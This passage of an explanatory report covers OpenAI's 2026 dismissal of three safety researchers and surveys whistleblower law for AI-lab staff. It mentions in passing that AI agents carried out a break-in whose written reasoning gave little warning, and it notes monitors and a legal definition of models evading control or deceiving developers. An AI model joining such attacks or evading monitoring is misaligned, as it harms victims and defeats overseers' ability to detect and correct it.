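OpenAI responded the next day in a post on X and an internal memo. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI wrote in the post that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three called the company's reasons pretexts. OpenAI denied this and said it had not abandoned its commitment to safety.

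The two sides contradict each other most directly on whether the rules were clear. OpenAI describes "clear policies", while Korbak and colleagues say the company was developing its policies "in real time". But the three did different work, so the rules may have been clearer for some of them than for others.

### Tomek Korbak and METR

Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. ABC News reports that he received no further details. OpenAI has not confirmed his account. It told Forlini that all three had broken its rules but did not link the dismissals to communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

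In his defence, he says that the investigation had no precedent and that he made every effort to follow OpenAI's policies as they then stood. He adds that METR could hardly trust the company's cooperation without close communication. This is plausible, because an assessor who receives every answer three days late, after a lawyer has edited it, has reason to wonder whether the lawyer removed something.

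The phrase "the way I communicated" could mean several quite different things:

- He used a channel that OpenAI had not approved, such as a private messaging app.
- He gave METR technical details that it didn't need for the investigation.
- He told METR something about the incident that the company wanted to keep from it.
- He spoke to METR about other subjects, or after the investigation was over.

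Using the wrong app would breach procedure, but on its own it would seem to call for a warning rather than escorting him out of the building. Handing over the design of an unreleased model for no good reason would be much more serious, though less so than giving it to a competitor. If OpenAI's real complaint was that he had been too frank about the incident, the company would have dismissed him for helping an independent investigation it had commissioned.

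METR could probably clear up part of this, since it knows what Korbak sent and whether any of it was unexpected. It might not be free to do so, because assessors usually owe the lab confidentiality. The timing is also unexplained. METR published its report in late August, and OpenAI dismissed Korbak about a month later. Either OpenAI took weeks to discover something he did during the investigation or to decide how to respond, or its complaint concerned later contact.

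Because OpenAI gave no written reason, Korbak's recollection is the only public evidence of what the company told him. No one can hold OpenAI to that explanation, and OpenAI can't easily show that he misheard it. Employers have legal reasons to be cautious, so the omission doesn't show that OpenAI's reason was bad.

### Mikita Balesni and the work between companies

Before joining OpenAI, Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. When OpenAI dismissed him, he was working with people from other companies on commitments to keep frontier models monitorable. According to Free Press Journal, he has said that he was dismissed for "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations". In his post on X, he wrote that, in his view, the company had punished the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI has not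 publicly made a specific allegation against him.

This work needs several companies because no lab can easily do it alone. If a less readable design makes models better, a lab that refuses to use it may fall behind labs that use it. Each lab would be more willing to hold back if it knew the others would too. But to agree on a limit, they have to say what they are limiting, which requires some discussion of how their models work.

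OpenAI's security case may be strongest for Balesni's kind of work, whatever he personally did, because the people he needed to persuade could include competitors who could use what they learned. Suppose a researcher proposes a limit on how much reasoning any company's model may do between one written step and the next. A rival's engineers will wonder why the researcher chose that number. If it happens to lie just below what the researcher's own lab has achieved, the proposal reveals roughly where that lab stands, even if it never mentions the lab's models.

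In the letter, the three reply that Balesni coordinated with board members and top executives, understood senior people at OpenAI to support the work, kept checking in with his managers, and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, had decided alone what to remove from his document. If Balesni's managers saw his materials and approved them, it would be hard for OpenAI to call sharing them misconduct.

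The letter doesn't quite say that they did. An executive can support a project without having read the draft that an employee sends out, and "checked in" could mean anything from a formal approval to a remark in a weekly meeting. Balesni's emails with his managers would probably settle the matter. OpenAI has them, since they passed through its systems, but Balesni presumably lost access to his when he lost his job.

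Greenblatt's role is also unclear. Redwood Research, where he was a researcher, is not a rival lab, and discussing limits on model designs with him could have been an ordinary part of Balesni's work. But Greenblatt was not on METR's staff, so any arrangement OpenAI had with METR would not automatically have covered him.

### Jasmine Wang and the executive's email

Wang says the reason OpenAI gave for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, her case has little to do with outsiders. She had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025, where she helped lead its work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). She also coined the term "pacing", which became popular through *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed.

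She says the executive had given her access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked IT to remove it, but IT didn't, and she couldn't remove it or log out herself. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own, and nothing showed whose they were. She accidentally clicked on a sensitive email. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

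If her account is accurate, most of the fault was OpenAI's. An employee who wants to spy on an executive doesn't usually ask to lose her access or report herself. In its statement of 1 October, the company mentioned policies on "accessing" information as well as handling it, which fits what she says she was told, but it didn't say whether the access was accidental.

Her story is unusually easy to check because her requests to IT and her message to the executive should carry dates, and the mail system may have recorded which of the executive's messages she opened and when. Evidence that she opened one email and promptly confessed would support her, but evidence that she opened thirty sensitive emails over two months, or forwarded even one, would be very damaging. OpenAI has not published these records or described their contents, and neither side has named the executive or given the subject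 of the email.

Korbak and colleagues also mention a rumour about "a shared board-level memo". They write that OpenAI never raised it with them, so they have had no chance to answer what they believe is a mistaken assumption. They don't connect the memo with the email that Wang opened. If the memo influenced the decision, OpenAI dismissed people partly over an accusation it never put to them. Otherwise, the rumour has harmed them for no reason, and the company could have helped by correcting it.

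The security team had reportedly suspected Wang, along with the two men, of passing design details to Greenblatt. She says she was given an unrelated reason for her dismissal. The suspicion may have come to nothing, leading the company to fall back on a different offence, or the company may have had several complaints and mentioned only one.

### The "pattern of misconduct"

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three employees, including several clear violations of its policies for handling information. This claim is stronger than the one in its official post. If true, it would answer the most natural objection to the dismissals, that each offence, as the researchers describe it, sounds too small to end a career.

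The claim could mean that each of the three people broke the rules several times. If so, their explanations may leave out a good deal, since each covers only one kind of conduct. It could also mean that OpenAI added up three separate incidents, one per person, involving METR, work with other companies and an inbox. Calling those a pattern would be misleading unless the three had acted together. OpenAI has given no numbers or dates to show which meaning is right.

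Dismissing all three at once is also consistent with either a security reason or retaliation. A single investigation may have found separate breaches and concluded all the cases at the same time. Or the company may have wanted to remove a troublesome group and then looked for grounds to dismiss each member. According to Free Press Journal, the Wall Street Journal reported that the three had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep AI systems visible and open to outside scrutiny. The section "How to tell a security reason from retaliation" describes evidence that would distinguish these explanations.

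The researchers' strongest denial, that they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company, is similarly ambiguous. Taken literally, it seems to conflict with Korbak's job, because METR could not have investigated the break-in without seeing confidential information. They presumably mean that they shared nothing confidential without permission. The disagreement may therefore be more about who permitted the sharing than about what they shared.

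### Why the case is hard

Korbak and Balesni's job was to talk to outsiders about sensitive subjects, so an investigator can infer almost nothing about guilt from the amount of contact and has to check whether each message stayed within limits that somebody had set. Linwei Ding's case didn't raise this question, because copying files to a personal account was clearly not part of his job at Google.

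Those limits were apparently still changing. Suppose an assessor asks during an investigation why the agents' written reasoning gave so little warning of what they were about to do. To answer honestly, an employee might have to say that reasoning in newer models has become harder to read, and explain why. The employee can answer at once, wait two days for a lawyer while the assessor's questions pile up, or say something vague. If the company has no written rule, the employee will probably do what colleagues did last time. A month later, a security officer who was not in the room may read the answer and conclude that the employee described an unreleased design to an outsider.

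OpenAI's reference to "clear policies" and the researchers' account of rules written "in real time" could both be accurate. A company can have a clear general rule against sharing confidential information without approval, while nobody is sure what counts as approval during an unprecedented investigation. OpenAI could reasonably say that a manager who told Korbak to give METR whatever it needed had not approved every later message, and Korbak could just as reasonably have believed that the manager had.

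The company could resolve much of this by publishing the rules that it says the three broke, with the dates on which they took effect. That would reveal no model design and no private messages. If a rule dates from the spring and forbids discussing architectures with anyone outside a named list, the researchers' defence becomes much weaker. If it dates from mid-September, OpenAI may have judged conduct in August by a standard that didn't exist yet. The company does have fair reasons not to publish the rest of its evidence, since describing a leaked secret can leak it again, and it also has to think about the privacy of the people involved and a possible lawsuit. (Whether the law protects disclosures to an assessor is a separate matter, which "Which disclosures the law protects" covers.)

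The silence affects the people who still work there. Korbak and colleagues write that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Wang went further and told her former colleagues that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be next. Three people who have just lost their jobs are not neutral judges of the mood there, and they have published no evidence of how many colleagues are worried. But the worry would be reasonable even if OpenAI was right about all three, because staff who don't know which message crossed the line can protect themselves only by sending fewer messages, including ones the company wants.

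### Congress and the months since

On 10 August, before the dismissals, Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent security failures. Both companies replied, but in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from 2 September, Casar complained that neither had been as open as the members had asked.

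On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked him 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. Straightforward answers would fill most of the gaps in the public record.

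The letter also takes a side by calling the three "apparent whistleblowers", which they may not be. Korbak and Balesni say they were doing authorised work with outsiders, and Wang says she clicked on the wrong email. Neither explanation involves exposing something that OpenAI wanted to hide. If their accounts are right, OpenAI treated them unfairly, which matters whether or not they were whistleblowers.

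As a clearer example of an ignored warning, the lawmakers cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's reply to Casar on 31 August did not mention these warnings. Constantin's article does not identify the two employees as among those dismissed. Around the time of the October letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. That result is encouraging for the new monitors and suggests that the employees' concern about the earlier monitoring had merit.

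The members asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until independent oversight exists. According to their letter, the company had stopped training, testing and tool use for those models. The whistleblower promise would need tighter wording before a careful company could make it. As Constantin summarises it, the promise has no obvious exception for an employee who sends a rival a model's full design because the design is unsafe.

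Twenty members writing on their own cannot compel a company to answer, because that requires a subpoena, which normally comes from a committee. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by the deadline, though it may have answered privately.

Evidence so far is mixed on whether OpenAI is retreating from outside scrutiny, as the researchers feared. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports that the company announced on 2 November that outside researchers from Cathedral Systems would work with its teams and models in a new security "sprint". OpenAI is therefore still bringing in outsiders, but a short project to improve its security is different from giving safety assessors permanent access like an employee's, and the announcement doesn't settle what METR will be allowed to see.

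The courts may eventually produce more evidence than Congress. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Korbak and Balesni both worked on the investigation that followed the attack. If the state's lawyers ask for OpenAI's communications with METR, they may obtain some of the messages that Korbak says he was dismissed over.

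## Which disclosures the law protects

A lab can dismiss an at-will employee over an email it dislikes unless a statute forbids it. Legal protection depends on who the employee is, what the disclosure is about and who receives it, and the employee normally has to meet the law's conditions on all three. The tester in the first section, who sends a regulator proof that her managers lied about a dangerous model, would probably be protected in California. She probably wouldn't be if she gave the same proof to a newspaper, although the danger and her motive would be the same.

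The laws also differ in how much they help. A ban on retaliation lets a dismissed employee sue for damages or reinstatement. Other laws only stop a company from enforcing a contract or suing over a trade secret, so an employee with both protections can still lose their job.

### California

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. An employer may not punish an employee for giving information to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation of law, so a reasonable mistake doesn't forfeit protection. The section applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, as it is for many safety staff. It also forbids punishing someone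 because the employer believes they have made such a report or may make one, which matters when a leak investigation identifies the wrong person.

This law has two big limits for AI labs. It doesn't protect disclosures about a danger that breaks no law, and it doesn't apply to employers' rules that protect trade secrets or to action against employees who break those rules. A lab that dismissed someone for sending a regulator an unpublished training method would cite the second limit.

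SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, partly removes the first. According to the text on FindLaw, a frontier developer may not stop a "covered employee" from disclosing information, or punish them for disclosing it, to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the issue. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules or that a catastrophic risk from its activities puts public health or safety in "specific and substantial danger". This part of SB 53 has no exception for trade secrets.

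A covered employee is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include harm from stolen model weights, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. Neither reading covers contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

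The danger also has to be very large. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the definition of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
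- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a researcher finds that a new model makes it easy for a criminal to shut down hospital networks. She may expect hundreds of deaths, but LawAI would put the risk outside the definition because a person would be directing the attack. The threshold is also hard for employees to apply, because a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous can rarely say whether it would hurt 30 people or 300.

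The other route, reporting a violation, is probably more useful. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Breaking any of these rules is illegal, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it, including one who doesn't work on safety. For example, an accountant who learns that the lab skipped a test it promised in its framework could tell the Attorney General without having to estimate how many people might die.

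Large developers must also run an internal channel for covered employees to report anonymously. The California Legislature set a lower standard for using it, requiring a good-faith belief that the information indicates a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that the company must update the employee every month and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses.

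LawAI notes that an employee can meet the channel's lower standard of good faith and still lack the "reasonable cause" that the ban on retaliation requires. Employees could therefore use the channel without realizing they are unprotected. Nothing explicitly forbids the company from trying to identify who sent an anonymous report, which may not be hard if only a few dozen people can use the channel. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue, so the real deterrent is a lawsuit by the employee.

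### Three federal laws written for other purposes

Congress has passed no whistleblower law for AI companies, but three older federal provisions can help their staff.

The first is a 2016 immunity in federal trade-secret law, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b). It protects people from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers trade secrets in court documents filed under seal. Employers are supposed to mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees. An employer that leaves it out can't collect punitive damages or legal fees from the employee in a trade-secret suit.

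This immunity covers contractors as well as employees, but it does not forbid dismissal. Its wording also leaves out dangers that break no law. A researcher is clearly covered if she shows her lawyer a confidential test result and asks whether the company has broken the law. The wording does not cover her if she already knows that it hasn't and wants to ask whom she can warn, though the lawyer's duty of secrecy makes a lawsuit over that conversation unlikely.

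The second provision is the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 21F-17, which bars anyone from taking "any action to impede" someone from communicating with the commission's staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that made employees give up whistleblower rewards. In 2024 whistleblowers made a similar allegation about OpenAI's agreements.

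For an AI researcher, the rule matters mainly when a lab lies to investors about a danger. If a lab tells investors that its weights are secure when its security staff know they aren't, an employee can report this to the SEC even if her contract forbids it. The related ban on retaliation in the Dodd-Frank Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). An employee who is fired after telling only her boss can't use it.

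The third protection is Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, which covers employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. They can take a complaint about pay or working conditions to anyone, including a journalist. Section 7 excludes supervisors, and therefore many senior researchers, and it generally doesn't protect employees who reveal trade secrets.

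It is hard to say whether a safety complaint concerns working conditions. In *Orchard Park Health Care Center* (2004), the labour board ruled against nursing-home workers who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they had complained for the residents' sake and not their own. The OpenAI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* acted together, but by the same reasoning their petition may not qualify for protection, because it is about how fast companies should build AI. A joint letter asking when the company will dismiss people for talking to outsiders has a much better chance, since it concerns the signers' own jobs.

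### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower section. Employees in the state rely on section 740 of its Labor Law, which is broader than California's general law. Section 740 covers former employees and many individual contractors, and it protects reports to a supervisor or a public body about a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if nobody has broken a law. An employee who goes to a public body must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer first, except in cases such as imminent and serious danger. LawAI notes that the New York standard can cover harm to a single person.

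*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that states mostly protect only reports of illegality and treats New York as the exception. Illinois is another exception, because its general Whistleblower Act has covered reports of substantial and specific dangers since January 2025. The Act also protects employees who report violations of state law, including breaches of SB 315, the state's new frontier AI law, whether or not SB 315 protects employees itself.

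These laws help people who work in New York or Illinois. Most staff at the big American labs work in California, where the threshold is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

### What Congress is considering

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give employees across the country something closer to the New York standard. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with support from both parties, and it went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). In early December 2026 it is still a proposal. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Sayidali and colleagues called the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December. If the final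 version leaves the amendment out, the separate bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill covers security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology and "AI violations", a term that includes breaking federal law and failing to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. According to a summary by Congress Docket, employees and independent contractors could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company with authority to investigate. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to court if there was no final decision within 180 days.

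The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups have backed the bill, and gives Grassley's main argument that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage people from coming forward. AIWI also supports the bill but says it may not protect the staff of firms that labs hire to test their models, or employees who report violations of state AI laws. The second gap matters because, for now, the most detailed rules for frontier labs are state laws.

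Other bills have been less consistent. A June draft of the Great American AI Act, published by Congressman Jay Obernolte, would have banned retaliation against employees and contractors. The FRONTIER Act, which he and Lori Trahan introduced the next month, had no such section, an omission Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill created a confidential way for anyone to report an incident to the government but did nothing to stop a lab from dismissing an employee who used it. The bill would also have overridden SB 53. However, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three main frontier AI bills now before Congress, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would displace stronger state laws.

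Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) describes a narrower bill from October that would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies the Federal Trade Commission regulates. The commission polices deceptive business practices, so the bill could help an employee whose lab misled customers about safety.

### The European Union

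The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that Act from 2 August 2026. The Directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and the staff of suppliers if they learned of the breach through work and had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. They can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. They are also not liable for revealing a trade secret if they had reasonable grounds to think this was necessary to expose the breach.

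The directive protects reports of breaches, so in principle it has the same gap as section 1102.5, but the AI Act's duties are broad enough to make the gap smaller. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models adequately secure. An employee who thinks a released model is dangerous can therefore often argue that the company has breached one of these duties. The argument is weaker for a model still in development, because the Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market.

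The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People can write in any official EU language and attach documents. The tool encrypts reports and lets the office send updates and further questions to anonymous reporters. The directive treats a report to an EU body like one to a national authority, so it protects the person who sends it. That protection comes through the national laws of member states and would be hard to use for a researcher working for an American company in San Francisco, though the anonymity would still be useful.

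The directive is the only law here that expressly protects some disclosures to the general public. A whistleblower can go public if an authority has failed to take appropriate action, normally within three months, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

### Who may receive what

The table leaves out section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act because its protection for joint complaints about working conditions depends much less on who receives them. A "no" means the law doesn't protect a disclosure to that recipient, not that the law forbids it.

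| Recipient | SB 53 | Section 1102.5 | Trade-secret immunity | SEC rule | Proposed federal Act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board member | Probably | Probably | No, but rarely needed | No | Probably | Yes, through the company's channel |
| Regulator | Attorney General or federal authority | Yes | Yes, in confidence | SEC staff only | Yes | Yes |
| Employee's lawyer | No | No | Yes, in confidence | No | No | No |
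| Outside assessor | No | No | No | No | No | Only if it runs the company's channel |
| Outside researcher | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Journalist | No | No | No | No | No | Only under the conditions for going public |

Reports to the board are probably protected. The Californian laws cover reports to a "person with authority over" the employee, and a board plainly has authority over everyone in the company, but a lab could argue that a single outside director does not. LawAI also warns that SB 53's phrase "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, so an OpenAI employee who privately answered Representative Casar's questions could be taking a risk.

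Unlike METR, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, is presumably a federal authority, so a covered employee could report a catastrophic danger to it. The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work for a foreign government, and the American laws don't clearly protect disclosures to it.

### Four disclosures under today's law

**A security memo to the board.** Aschenbrenner wrote his memo in 2023, before SB 53 existed. An employee who wrote one now would have a fairly good case for protection. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it secures unreleased weights, so a memo showing that the company doesn't follow its published framework would report a violation of law. A memo that merely called the published measures too weak would be harder to defend. The writer would have to be a covered employee and argue that theft could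 plausibly lead to a catastrophe, such as a terrorist group using the stolen model to build a weapon. The proposed federal Act would make this much simpler, because one of the two things it covers is a lapse that could let someone steal the technology.

None of these laws would protect an employee who sent outside researchers a draft plan for preparing for AGI. Such a plan doesn't report a violation or a specific danger, and outside researchers aren't among the recipients the laws list. The laws wouldn't protect the employee even if the plan contained nothing secret, as Aschenbrenner says of his. A lab can dismiss an at-will employee for sharing a harmless document, so whether the document was confidential affects how fair the dismissal was more than whether it was lawful.

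**Incident details given to an invited assessor.** The employee needs no whistleblower law while the company approves of the conversation. If the company later decides that the employee told the assessor too much, which may be what happened to Korbak, the employee can rely only on the company's permission. The Californian laws don't cover reports to METR because it is a private nonprofit.

Reporting the same facts to the government might not have been safe either. The Hugging Face break-in was a cyberattack by AI agents, but it fell far short of 50 casualties, and an employee would have to show that it could foreseeably have led to harm on that scale. The employee could instead argue that the intrusion broke a computer-crime law, but those laws generally require a person who acted knowingly. Sayidali and colleagues use this incident as their example of a warning that current law may not protect.

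**A model design given to a journalist.** This disclosure has the weakest claim to protection of the four. No American law in the table protects it, and the lab could sue the source for taking a trade secret. The EU's rule on going public probably wouldn't protect it either, because the source would need reasonable grounds to think that revealing the design was necessary to expose a breach. A general warning that the model is hard to monitor would harm the lab's security far less, but California law wouldn't protect that either if it went to a journalist.

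### The gap and whether to close it

The third disclosure falls into the main gap in protection, which is telling a private body about a danger that breaks no law. New York, Illinois and, to some extent, SB 53 already protect warnings about such dangers, and the proposed federal Act would extend this protection to the whole country. But all of them protect employees only if they tell the government or someone at the company. The EU directive allows a wider range of recipients but covers only breaches of the law.

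The argument for closing the gap is that assessors can do things officials often can't. METR could read the agents' messages and work out why they had joined the attack. California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken a law, and LawAI thinks state agencies still need to acquire the expertise to judge these risks. Disclosing information to an assessor bound by confidentiality is also relatively safe.

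Governments are giving assessors a larger role. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) describes an accord that OpenAI's president signed two days before the autumn dismissals. One of its four commitments is to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Employees have little reason to tell an auditor more than the company's lawyers have approved if they could lose their jobs for it.

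Supporters can also point out that Congress gives federal employees much wider protection. These employees may tell almost anyone about a substantial and specific danger, unless a statute forbids it or the information is classified. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, learned in 2003 that his agency was cancelling overnight missions shortly after warning marshals of a possible hijacking plot. He told a reporter, and the agency reversed the decision within a day. It later dismissed him for revealing sensitive security information, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that no statute had prohibited his disclosure.

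The same case also supports the other side. If the agency had kept to its plan, MacLean's disclosure would have revealed to hijackers which flights had no marshals. He judged the risk correctly, but a law that protects everyone with a reasonable belief will also protect people who misjudge it, and a lab can't make a design secret again once it has been published.

"Reasonable belief" may also be an especially weak filter in AI. Many respected researchers think that building more capable models is dangerous, so an employee could reasonably believe this of almost any secret project. Someone caught passing a design to a friend at a nonprofit could then say he was warning about a danger, and the lab would have to argue in court about the future of AI before it could safely fire him. The requirement that a danger be "specific" would defeat the vaguest of these claims, but an employee could still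 attach a real secret to a specific and sincere warning.

This objection is strong against protecting disclosures to any private person, but much weaker against protecting disclosures to a short list of assessors. British law, which covers Google DeepMind's staff in London, already has a roughly similar rule. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reveal that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if no one has broken a law. A worker who reports to an outsider through a procedure the employer has authorised has the same protection as one who tells the employer. An American version could cover incident details and test results shared under a confidentiality agreement, and exclude model weights and any secret the assessor doesn't need. It would have protected an employee who told METR too much about an incident, but not one who sent a design to a journalist.

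Such a rule would still let the lab choose the assessor and decide what the procedure covers. A lab that feared frank employees could authorise reports on only one incident, or authorise no reports at all. A legislature could prevent this by letting a regulator choose the assessors and the subjects that reports may cover, so that an employee's protection no longer depended on permission from the lab she was reporting.

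## How to tell a security reason from retaliation

When a lab dismisses a critic for leaking, finding out whether the critic leaked doesn't settle whether the dismissal was retaliation, though people usually argue about the leak. A lab can honestly but wrongly conclude that a researcher gave away a secret. Dismissing her is then unfair, but it isn't punishment for dissent. A dismissal can also be retaliation when the researcher did break a confidentiality rule, if the lab would have ignored the breach had he not embarrassed the chief executive a month earlier.

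### Pretext and mixed motives

A pretext is a stated reason for a dismissal that hides the real one. In *Niswander v. The Cincinnati Insurance Company*, a federal appeals court ruling, Judge Gilman (2008) listed three ways to show one: the stated reason had no basis in fact, did not actually motivate the dismissal, or was insufficient to motivate it. Suppose a lab says it dismissed a researcher for forwarding a confidential slide. That would be a pretext if she never forwarded it. It would probably also be one if her managers had known for a year that she forwarded it and ignored it until she complained to the board, or if the lab normally just gives people a reminder for forwarding such slides.

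A dismissal has mixed motives when a legitimate reason and a retaliatory one both contributed. The lab may be angry about the slide and also glad to be rid of a critic. This is probably common, because managers tend to give less benefit of the doubt to someone who has argued with them for a year. In these cases, looking for a single true reason will mislead.

### What each side has to prove

Many courts used to decide whistleblower cases with a three-step test. The employee presented basic evidence of retaliation, the employer gave a legitimate reason for its action, and the employee then had to prove that this reason was a pretext. The test works badly when an employer has mixed motives, because an employee can rarely show that a genuine reason was a pretext.

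Wallen Lawson, who managed a sales territory in California for the paint maker PPG, lost under this test. He says his supervisor ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to colours nobody had asked for, so that the shop would have to sell it cheaply and PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's ethics hotline. PPG eventually stopped the practice, but the same supervisor kept assessing Lawson's work and, some months later, recommended firing him for poor performance. Lawson had often missed his sales targets, and a federal trial court ruled that he had too little evidence of pretext.

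Justice Kruger (2022), in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that this was the wrong test. Since 2003, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, California has had a different one for claims under its general whistleblower law:

1. The employee must show it is more likely than not that the protected report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. Other, legitimate factors may have contributed too.
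2. The employer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

The standard of proof in the second step matters a lot. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that a lab would have dismissed the researcher over the slide even if she had never complained. Under the usual civil standard of "more likely than not", the lab would win. But California requires clear and convincing evidence at this step, which judges tell juries must make a fact highly probable, and 60% falls short of that. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, sets the same two steps for the employees it covers.

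PPG objected that such a low initial burden would send meritless claims to trial. Kruger answered that the legislature had chosen the standard, and that an employer can still win before trial if it shows it would have made the same decision anyway.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) concerned a similar two-step test in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud on shareholders. Trevor Murray wrote research for clients of the bank UBS and had to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant his research. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong review, recommended removing him, and UBS fired him. The justices ruled unanimously that Murray did not have to prove "retaliatory intent", meaning something like ill will.

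Even a well-meant dismissal can break the law. Employment Law Worldview's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds SOX Whistleblowers Not Required to Show Retaliatory Intent* explains that Murray would have met his burden even if UBS had moved him out because it thought he'd be happier in a job without certification duties. A lab that calmly decides a safety researcher "isn't a good fit any more" because of what she reported is in much the same position. California law may be slightly harder on employees, since Kruger wrote that liability does require retaliatory intent, though she didn't equate intent with ill will.

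In 2025 the appeals court threw out Murray's verdict again because the trial judge had told jurors that it was enough if his report "tended to affect" the decision. The majority held that a "contributing factor" must actually have contributed to the decision.

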